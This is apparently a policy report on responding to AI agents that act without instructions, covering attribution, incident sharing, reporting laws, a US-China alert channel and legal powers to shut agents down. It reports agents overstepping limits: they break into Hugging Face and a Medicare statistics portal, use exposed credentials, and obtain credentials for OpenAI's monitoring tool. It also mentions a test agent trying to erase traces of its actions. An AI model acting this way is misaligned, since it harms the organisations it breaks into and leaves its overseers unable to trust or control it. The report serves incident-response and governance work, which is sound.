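Deterrence works by threatening whoever might choose to attack. If an agent acted without instructions, nobody made that choice, so a threat of retaliation couldn't have discouraged it. This argument rests mostly on the meaning of deterrence, and there is little evidence yet on how governments would behave. Even so, fines or lawsuits could persuade operators to be more careful.

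*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes three questions about operations between states: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Answering one does not settle the others. If we apply these questions loosely to the Hugging Face intrusion, the answer to all three is OpenAI. But OpenAI commanded a test, not a break-in, so investigators would also have to ask whether anyone ordered the harmful act itself.

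Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police report. Uncertainty about intent could be far more dangerous between governments. A Just Security article warns of escalation if a government loses control of agents it has told to attack real targets. The victim might correctly identify the agents as that government's but wrongly conclude that the government had ordered everything they did. RAND's players found that the right response to China would be nearly the opposite of the right response to an uncontrolled agent.

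### Identifiers and activity records

Some researchers want agents to carry identifiers so that a victim would know whom to call. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people must be able to identify agents before they can govern them. Identifying them is hard because a single incident may involve several models, running copies, agents and subagents. The paper proposes durable identifiers tied to a coherent set of goals, but the provider's name and an account number would be enough for responders to start a phone call.

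Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, explain that Google's Agent2Agent protocol protects the connection between two agents but doesn't reveal who built either one or which model it runs. They call for open standards for verifying agents' identities. According to TechInformed, the May 2026 guidance from CISA and its foreign partners advises operators to keep a trusted registry, tie each agent's identity to an authorised role and refuse access to unlisted agents. In November 2026, *AI and Cybersecurity*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, still listed more research on agent identity among its options for policymakers.

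A registry would help an organisation recognise its own agents and those of its partners. It would be less useful against an agent that logs in as a person, as OpenAI's agents did with exposed login details, because the service's operators would see a customer's account and have no reason to ask for an agent's identifier.

Investigators could learn more from activity records, which could show what the operator asked for and where the agent departed from it. Hayum and colleagues want these records to be complete and unalterable, and to cover an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. They have to be unalterable because an agent may try to remove traces of what it did, like the one in the AI Security Institute's test. But the operator would normally hold the records, so a victim would still have to find the operator and persuade it to share them.

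None of this works reliably when people run a model on their own computers. No provider logs the requests, and whoever controls the software can remove the identifier or turn off the records. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their method, and Bollinger and colleagues expect outsiders to see less as agents move from cloud services to private machines. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies that keep accounts and logs, so open weights alone don't cause the problem.

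Investigators would then have to return to older methods. Rid and Buchanan note that rented servers can lead to registration details and logs held by the hosting company. Even these records might not lead to a responsible person if an agent could earn money and pay for its own hosting, which Hayum and colleagues think may soon be possible.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Journalists often call such agents "rogue". *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) uses the word for what the agencies call control incidents. Desai objects that the word makes it seem as if the companies could have done little to control the agents they made. He thinks a company that doesn't specify what its software may do should expect the software to try every route to its goal. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable also thinks the word deflects blame, according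 to *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (Collins, 2026).

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) make the more ambitious argument that a truly general intelligence would question an absurd order, whereas a language model only extends a story that somebody else began and so can't take responsibility for it. One of Anthropic's incidents is awkward for this view, because the newest model stopped when it recognised that it had reached a real company. They could reply that stopping was also part of the story, but then it is hard to see what behaviour would count as evidence against their view.

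The practical reason for wanting a separate category is that if nobody directed the agent, police can't stop the attack by arresting whoever started it, and the operator has to suspect its other agents. The Just Security article treats failures of control as a present problem exposed by the recent incidents, and NIST, NSA and CISA think agents' autonomy creates problems that ordinary security practice doesn't cover.

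The agencies' definition of "uninstructed" resolves much of the complaint about blame, because it concerns who directed the action, not whether the operator was careless. The agencies list an agent exploiting a weakness introduced by human error as a possible control incident. OpenAI's agents could therefore have acted without instructions, and OpenAI could still be at fault.

The critics' case is stronger when an operator's instructions are very broad, as they arguably were in Anthropic's hacking tests, because the operator then has an obvious interest in claiming that the result was uninstructed. The definition includes implicit limits, but people may disagree afterwards about what those limits were.

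The case for a separate category of uninstructed actions also holds up under the test, though the distinction matters less at the start of a response. The agencies count a hijacked agent's actions as instructed, but in either case the operator would begin by cutting off the agent, saving the records and warning anyone it had reached. After a hijacking, the operator would then look for the attacker and any planted text. After an uninstructed action, the operator would instead have to examine every agent with the same model and a similar task, because those agents could do the same thing without an attacker.

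People may call a hijacked agent "rogue" as readily as one that nobody directed, so the word obscures the difference. If players report that "a rogue agent did it", the facilitator could ask who was running the agent, whether anyone had told it to do this, and how sure they are of each answer.

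## How would providers and governments coordinate?

Even after responders know whose agent they are dealing with, several organisations have to act, because no single one has the records, access and authority to end the incident. Most of the channels between these organisations are voluntary. A few laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents to governments, but much of what happened in 2026 would probably fall outside these laws.

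### Who holds what

| Organisation | What it holds | What it can do | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Logs of the model's inputs and outputs, customer accounts | Refuse the agent's requests | Records of what happened on other people's machines |
| Infrastructure provider | Rented machines, storage, payment details | Suspend an account, save a copy of a machine | A reason to suspect an ordinary-looking customer |
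| Software maker | The program's source code | Fix the weakness | A list of who was attacked through it |
| Victim | Affected machines and their logs | Disconnect, clean up, change passwords | The agent's instructions, and the names of other victims |
| National cyber agency | Reports from many organisations, contacts abroad | Warn everyone at risk | Anything that nobody has reported |

If the model provider acts first and cuts off the agent, the stolen files remain in a storage account that only the infrastructure provider can freeze, the weakness remains until the software maker fixes it, and other victims don't know they have anything to clean up. If the infrastructure provider acts first, the agent may open an account elsewhere.

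Coordination is easier when one company has more than one of these roles. OpenAI was both operator and model provider in the Hugging Face intrusion. But it still needed JFrog to fix the software store, and its agents had used accounts on four outside services.

### Nine days to reach the right officials

A warning can take a long time to reach the people who need it even when everybody is willing to cooperate, as an Australian case shows. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal and retrieved some non-public data. The portal was run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Unlike the agents in OpenAI's hacking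 tests, this one had not been told to break into anything.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. The team described a vulnerability and what the model had read, said it had found no evidence that patients' records were accessed, and offered a briefing. Agency staff first noticed the email the following afternoon, a Friday, during a daily check of the inbox. They began validating the report on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday.

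| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in, 19 June | OpenAI has documented it, 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI has documented it, 12 August | Email to Services Australia, 10 September | 29 days |
| Email arrives, 10 September | Staff see it, 11 September | 35½ hours |
| Email arrives, 10 September | Prime minister's office and national cyber officials informed | 9 days |

*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure. *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* (White) reports that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October and described new internal measures. Albanese's complaint seems fair, because OpenAI accounts for most of the delay. But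 the disclosure email also went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, even though Services Australia had a security centre that worked around the clock.

Both organisations had a channel and used it roughly as intended, but a message about an AI agent inside a government system looked like an ordinary bug report. An out-of-hours drill would therefore be worth running on a potential victim's public inbox as well as an operator's reporting channel.

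### CISA's playbook and the planned AI centre

CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, is the main US plan for sharing information about AI incidents. It came from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between CISA, other agencies, companies and foreign governments. It draws partly on the two exercises CISA held in 2024.

The playbook has checklists of what to send, such as how the organisation discovered the incident, which AI systems it affected and what traces the intruder left. CISA analyses the information and warns others. The sender can attach a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a common scheme that limits how widely recipients may share information. Participation is voluntary, so companies have no deadline. When the national sharing law is in force, it gives qualifying information legal protection.

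The playbook suits attacks on AI systems better than attacks by them. It defines an incident as something that endangers an AI system, another system that the AI enables or creates, or information stored on either. If an escaped test agent entered a water utility that used no AI, the utility could report an ordinary break-in to CISA, but the company whose agent broke in would have no obvious place under the definition. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon were still using the definition, but only for attacks on AI, and planned separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction. The playbook therefore remains a working reference for attacks on AI systems. The October practices partly cover attacks by AI systems, but they advise operators and do not set up a channel.

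The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share intelligence about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies already have centres of this kind, which collect warnings from members and circulate them, often without naming the source. The plan did not specify who could join the new centre, how quickly members would receive a warning, or whether an agent's own misbehaviour would count as a threat. Including small utilities could be valuable, since they would otherwise have no regular contact with AI companies.

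Under the plan, NIST was also to work with industry so that standards and response teams account for AI. In their slides, Raunak and Cihon mention "fly-away kits", portable equipment that responders take to a victim's site.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in AI systems, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Sharing information about capabilities is useful here because if one company discovers that its agents can cooperate to escape from a test, the others have good reason to check their own.

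Outsiders know little about how the agreement works in practice. The forum has not published a deadline for sharing, and a private agreement cannot give its members immunity from lawsuits or competition law. The forum's membership is also narrow. Hugging Face was a victim and Irregular ran faulty tests for two of the members, but neither company belonged to the forum when it announced the agreement. It would be useful to know whether Anthropic warned Meta through the forum about the fault in Irregular's tests before publishing its own account on 30 July.

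Members of a small group can trust one another with details they would not send to hundreds of companies. The Conficker Working Group had to split up partly because its main mailing list became too large. But the forum would need somebody to pass a usable warning to the organisations outside it, preferably within hours.

### The sharing law and what it protects

In the United States, companies that share information about break-ins rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (also called CISA, but separate from the agency). The law provides liability protection, an exemption from competition law and limits on disclosure, according to Legis1's *Why It Matters*. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* adds that the law limits how regulators may use the information and authorises companies to monitor for threats and operate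 defensive measures.

The law lapsed when its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Six weeks later, Congress extended it to 30 January 2026 in the bill that ended a government shutdown. President Trump signed a retroactive renewal on 3 February 2026, extending the law to 30 September (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). In September the House approved another extension, to 11 December 2026 (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*), so companies began December facing another possible lapse within days.

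A lapse doesn't make sharing illegal. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* advised companies to keep evaluating their practices in case the framework changed. During an incident, that probably means a lawyer reads each message before it is sent, which could take longer than writing it. Industry groups want a long-term renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. An exercise held during a lapse might show how much difference the protections make.

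Even when it is in force, the law fits agents imperfectly. It defines some of the information it protects in terms of malicious activity, and it is debatable whether an agent that nobody directed is acting maliciously. The law also protects information about security weaknesses and the harm an incident causes, so it would probably cover a warning about a flaw the agent had used, but it might not cover a finding that a certain model tends to break out of tests.

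### Competition law, liability and secrecy

Sharing technical warnings is somewhat less risky under competition law than companies fear. Rivals who exchange information may be suspected of collusion, but in 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break competition law, and the 2015 Act later added its exemption. Companies would take a greater risk if they agreed with each other to withdraw a model or delay a release, because that affects what customers can buy. Bills that would let a government block dangerous models offer one way to avoid this risk, because companies would not need to agree among themselves.

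Liability is harder to deal with because the sharing law protects sending a warning but does not excuse the break-in that the warning describes. A provider that tells a victim "our agent was in your database" has given the victim evidence for a lawsuit. Stronger protection might bring earlier warnings, but it could also weaken the incentive to prevent escapes. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, argues that developers already face too little accountability for safety failures. A reasonable compromise would be to stop courts from using a timely warning against its sender while letting the victim prove the case from other evidence. Companies would then have a reason to warn early but would still pay for the damage.

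Both providers and victims may be reluctant to share information. A provider's logs may contain other customers' data or details of unreleased research, and a victim may not want its customers to know how the intruder got in. These concerns fit Josephtlucas's suspicion that companies hold back because the risks outweigh the benefits. But even a small exchange can be useful. OpenAI and Hugging Face recognised from a few matching details that they were dealing with the same incident, without either company handing over all its logs.

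### What the reporting laws would catch

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice sets the reporting deadlines in days. Most leading Western developers have signed it, but Meta has refused. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that aligned most of its wording with SB 53.

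| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Would it cover the Hugging Face intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Probably, if the Act applied to the model |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Probably not |
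| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably not, even once in force |

The EU code is the best match because the incidents it requires companies to report within five days expressly include cyberattacks and models that copy out their own weights. But the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was unreleased. The code also expects its signatories to manage risks throughout a model's development, which suggests that it covers unreleased models. A company's lawyers could plausibly argue either side, which might take up much of the five days allowed for reporting.

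California's law sets a much higher bar. A loss of control or a theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins met none of these conditions.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour. A regulator might try to use this category because OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool, and ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception. The regulator would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic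 risk. An agent could therefore spread through dozens of companies and read their files without clearly triggering a report in California.

All three deadlines run from when the company discovers the incident or its model's involvement, so they would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the Medicare break-in. Counted from 12 August, a 72-hour report would have been due on 15 August, a five-day report on 17 August and a 15-day report on 27 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, so it would have missed all three. In the Hugging Face case, it announced its involvement the day after making the link, earlier than any of the deadlines would have required.

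The reports also go to authorities, and none of the three rules requires the developer to tell the victim, so a government office would have to pass the warning on, perhaps to another country. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that new Australian laws from 2027 may oblige AI companies to report security breaches by their products. A security breach would be a better trigger for reporting than an injury, because the duty would apply while responders could still limit the damage.

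Laws that require victims to report incidents may work faster. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, organisations in essential sectors such as energy and health must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The rule applies whether a criminal or an AI agent caused the incident. But victims can't report an intrusion until they notice it, and Services Australia had not noticed its own.

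### The US and China channel

An agent can enter a foreign hospital's network as easily as a domestic one, and a foreign government may take the intrusion for an attack. For this reason, RAND's players wanted a back channel to China set up before a crisis. In September 2026, *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, in The Jerusalem Post, described proposals for a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI and for human control over consequential cyberattacks.

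The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed to a channel at their Washington summit later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "SI" where China writes "AI". The two governments also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a further exchange due in November. A planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries is separate (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

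Very little else is public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. Three days later, after the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work. There is no public record of either country sending an alert through the channel.

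Al-Sayed examines the usual model for such a channel, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987. The centres run day and night and exchange short messages in a fixed format. She thinks a fixed format would be useful for AI because governments would have to settle technical and organisational questions in advance. But the nuclear centres report on the governments' own weapons, whereas AI companies hold most of the information about their agents. The US government learned of some of the 2026 break-ins only when companies reported themselves. She concludes that the channel would be pointless unless governments regulated those companies.

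"Pointless" is too strong, since a government could still pass on what a company volunteers. But her main objection is serious. The Medicare warning took nine days to get from one Australian agency's inbox to national cyber officials. A warning about a Chinese hospital would have to pass from an American company to the US government, then to Beijing, and then to the hospital.

It is also hard to decide which incidents governments should report to each other. Christopher LaRoche, whose article EconoTimes summarises, worries that without shared criteria one government could misread a technical accident as an attack. A low threshold could fill the channel with trivial alerts. If 20,000 incidents a year qualified, to take an illustrative figure, officials would receive about 55 alerts a day. If only threats to national security qualified, an agent might spend weeks in ordinary companies' networks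 before anyone sent an alert. A sensible first rule might be to report any agent that one country's companies find in the other's critical infrastructure, even if it has done no damage.

The recipient may also not believe a message saying that one of the sender's agents is in its power grid and that nobody ordered it, because a government would say the same thing to cover up a deliberate attack. The sender could make the claim easier to check by including when the agent was active, which addresses it used and which accounts it controlled, so that the recipient could compare these with its own logs. Some of these details might expose an American company's research or a weakness in a Chinese network, so each side would have reasons to leave them out.

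Rivalry between the United States and China affects even modest cooperation. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States kept its controls on chip exports out of the September talks. Bessent said in November that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warned that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue, but cited the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason to keep talking.

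MacCarthy and Schonander propose limiting the talks to a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiating an agreement, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). After a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled, they want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information. The two governments would probably accept no more than this at present, but it would at least introduce the people who would have to call each other during an incident.

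A channel between governments works only if somebody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments could send a test message every week and occasionally rehearse an incident, with an AI company from each country taking part. They would then know how long a warning takes to reach the people who run the affected machines.

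## Who has the authority to shut agents down?

A warning about an agent is useful only if a recipient has the authority to act on it. The people closest to an agent can usually stop it within minutes, under their employer's rules or a contract. Courts and governments can reach more machines, but they take longer, and many of their powers come from laws written to deal with crime or with telephone lines in wartime.

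### Staff and executives at the operator

An operator needs nobody's permission to stop its own agents, so the main question is who inside the company may give the order. The 2021 shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, is a good precedent. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May, an employee found a ransom demand on a company computer. A control-room supervisor ordered a stop, and staff had shut the whole pipeline by 6:10 a.m. The attackers had locked business computers, but the company had no sign that they had reached the pipeline's controls. The company began restarting the pipeline five days later, after thousands of petrol stations had run dry.

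The supervisor's decision was reasonable given what anyone knew at the time, but the only option for stopping the problem was a very large shutdown. Most agents can be stopped with much less disruption. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff only needed to end a test, but they let it continue.

Waiting to shut a system down can also be expensive. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent unwanted orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Staff had no written procedure for such an incident, and one attempted repair spread the fault to servers that had been working properly.

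OpenAI lets a paged employee end an experiment, while the US agencies want executives involved. These approaches are compatible if only an executive may restart the work. A company that also required an executive to stop an agent could lose several hours finding one.

### The companies an agent depends on

A model provider can refuse an agent's requests without a court order, under the terms its customers have accepted. If it suspends a single account, hardly anybody else notices. Finding the right accounts takes longer than suspending them. After Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code in September 2025, it spent ten days banning accounts as it identified them.

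Withdrawing a whole model avoids that search but cuts off every customer. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised this concern for businesses that depend on a model the government orders shut down. A hospital, for example, might lose its booking system because of an agent it had never heard of. A provider could reduce the harm by moving customers to an earlier version of the model, if that version did not have the same problem.

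Infrastructure providers also act under contract, sometimes within about a day. In January 2021 Amazon Web Services gave the social network Parler about 30 hours' notice before suspending its hosting, and a federal judge later declined to order Amazon to restore it. In November 2008 two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a hosting company that served several large botnets, and spam worldwide fell sharply overnight. The drop didn't last, because the Srizbi botnet could reconnect through backup domain names, which the security company FireEye held until it ran out of money to keep them.

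An agent may be using an innocent party's account, as in the Hugging Face incident. A provider that deletes such an account destroys the owner's files along with the evidence. Freezing the account and saving a copy would do less damage.

Domain registries can stop a domain name from working, which cuts off everything that depends on it. Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required the registries for general endings such as .com to act on good evidence that someone is using a name for a botnet or malicious software. Those contracts don't cover the registries for individual countries, some of which wanted a court order before they would block the Conficker worm's domain names.

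Even a court-approved takeover can cut off legitimate users. In June 2014 a US judge let Microsoft take control of nearly two dozen domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose customers included criminals spreading malicious software. Microsoft meant to block only the criminals, but its system failed under the load and cut off millions of legitimate users. Microsoft returned the domains within days. The judge had heard only Microsoft's side before signing the order, which is common in such cases because a warning would let criminals move. With an AI agent, there may be less reason to exclude the hosting company from the discussion, since it is probably not helping the agent.

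### Courts and other people's machines

US courts have gradually let the authorities do more to victims' infected computers. In the Coreflood case of 2011, a federal judge in Connecticut let the government replace a botnet's command servers and send commands to stop the malicious program on American machines. The FBI then asked owners for written consent before removing the program. In 2021, a judge in Texas let the FBI delete intruders' access tools from hundreds of email servers without asking the owners. The FBI did not fix the underlying weakness or look for other malicious software, so intruders could break into a server again if its owner did nothing.

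Since a rule change in December 2016, one judge can approve such operations across the country by issuing a warrant for remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. Investigators previously had to apply in each district.

In a recent operation, the FBI also changed the settings on victims' machines. Since at least 2024, a Russian military intelligence unit had been breaking into home and small-office routers and changing the setting that determines which computer looks up website addresses, so that it could send selected victims to imitation websites and steal their passwords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*, published in April 2026, describes how the FBI sent commands to the compromised routers in the United States. A court allowed the FBI to use these commands to collect evidence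 of the Russians' activity, restore the proper lookup settings and close the route the intruders had used.

The operation covered only American routers, although the Russians had compromised routers around the world. The government tested the commands extensively on the affected models, and it reports that they did not disturb the routers' normal functions or collect what people were sending or reading. Owners could undo the changes with a factory reset, and the FBI worked with internet providers to notify them.

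When the machines are in several countries, each government has to act on its own territory. On 31 August 2026, the United States and three European countries acted against Sality, a botnet running since 2003 whose infected computers passed commands directly to one another. American agencies seized domains in the United States, while Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others in Europe, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. The security company CrowdStrike diverted the infected machines' traffic, and the Shadowserver Foundation began working with internet providers to find and warn the owners.

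Authorities can be faster than that. In 2021 the Justice Department announced the email-server operation six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws. Six weeks is still far too long to stop an agent that can finish its work in a weekend, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Court-approved operations are better suited to cleaning up afterwards, which is also where the Conficker Working Group most needed legal power it didn't have.

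These warrants may also be harder to get if nobody told the agent to break in. They require probable cause to believe that somebody has committed a crime, and the main US computer-crime law punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally. In this case there may be no such person. This might not matter in the first days, when the intrusion looks like any other. It could matter after the operator comes forward, but by then the operator should be able to help without a warrant.

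The FBI was also able to prepare one set of commands because the Russians had made the same kind of change on each router. An agent may leave different programs on different hosts, so officials would have more to test and would be more likely to break something.

### Laboratories' promises to halt

Several AI companies have promised in writing to stop work if a model becomes too dangerous. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will halt further development if a model reaches a "critical" level of hacking ability, until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

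After the Hugging Face intrusion, several safety advocates thought OpenAI's models had met this definition (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, 25 July). OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about it. One advocate conceded that the wording was open to dispute because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this case may not have been severe enough. OpenAI was also interpreting the definition itself, although it would lose money from a halt.

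On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical ability in Astra, its next model, and would pause some of the work on it (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). The company wanted stricter safeguards on developing and testing the model before it continued (The Straits Times, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, 2026). OpenAI did not wait for proof that the model had critical ability, which seems sensible when the test itself may be dangerous.

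Later that month, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026) that OpenAI had stopped one type of training on its latest model for two weeks while it strengthened the research environment and extended its monitoring. By 19 August smaller training runs had resumed, but the largest planned run had not, and many Astra tasks were still on hold. In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

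Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggests that the Astra delay may be the first time a leading laboratory publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. So the promises have some effect. But OpenAI chose the start, scope and end of the pause, and said from the beginning that it would eventually release Astra. Axios also notes that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the industry will eventually need common safety standards, and that OpenAI should act alone until those exist.

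California's SB 53 makes these promises partly binding. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still drop a promise by rewriting its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

A promise to stop developing a model also does little about agents that have already spread. Even if OpenAI had paused all its training in July 2026, programs could have kept running on Hugging Face's servers.

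### Emergency powers in the United States, Europe and China

The US government can act quickly on its own computers. On the night of 13 December 2020, after intruders had tampered with network software made by SolarWinds, CISA issued a directive ordering federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions and report back by noon the next day. But CISA's directives bind only those agencies. It can advise a private company to disconnect a machine but can't use a directive to require it.

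The president has wider powers under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. In a declared national emergency, the president may close radio stations and other transmitters, which might include mobile networks. To close wired communications, the president must proclaim that there is a war or a threat of war involving the United States, which would be hard to justify if no country had sent the agent. Lawyers also disagree about how far a law written for telephones and telegraphs covers the internet, and a broad order would probably face a First Amendment challenge. No president is known to have used section 706 to shut down part of the internet.

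The law also has no obvious provision for stopping a single model in a data centre. It could let a president shut down a communications network that carries an agent's commands, but that would stop all the other traffic on the network too.

The EU's AI Act does concern models directly. Under Article 93, the European Commission may tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because this power governs what companies offer on the European market, it is less suited to an agent that has just escaped than to a model that has proved unsafe to sell. Withdrawing a model from sale wouldn't necessarily stop its developer from running it in a laboratory in California, and can't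 erase copies that other people have downloaded.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued in September 2025 sort incidents involving generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out responses for each phase from prevention to recovery. They call for companies to monitor models' inputs and outputs automatically and to act quickly in an emergency.

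The Chinese state's power to shut things down comes from laws and rules other than the guidelines. Regulators can suspend a generative AI service if its provider breaks the law and refuses to correct the problem. The Cybersecurity Law also allows the authorities to restrict communications in a particular region during a major security incident, with approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the government cut most of the region's internet access for about ten months.

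On paper, Chinese officials can therefore order a wider shutdown than American officials can, with much less legal risk, but they may not be able to find and stop a particular agent. Zhang and colleagues note that the existing Chinese rules mostly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes.

### The bills before Congress

Several American bills would create an explicit power to stop a model. None was law in early December 2026, and any that Congress hasn't passed when its current session ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals specifically with emergencies.

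| Bill | Who could act | What they could stop | Main limit in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce secretary | A release, or a model that poses an immediate danger | Most measures other than emergency orders wait 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | The release of any advanced model without approval | Built around decisions made before release |
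| FRONTIER Act (revised) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary, through CISA's director | A model, its users' access or particular accounts | Excludes incidents during structured testing |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Its emergency power would take effect almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes that power as "targeted" and limited to a "serious and immediate danger". An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its use, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. The power to suspend development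 could matter because several of the agents that escaped in 2026 were being tested. Hashim and colleagues also note that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice of requiring approval before advanced models are released.

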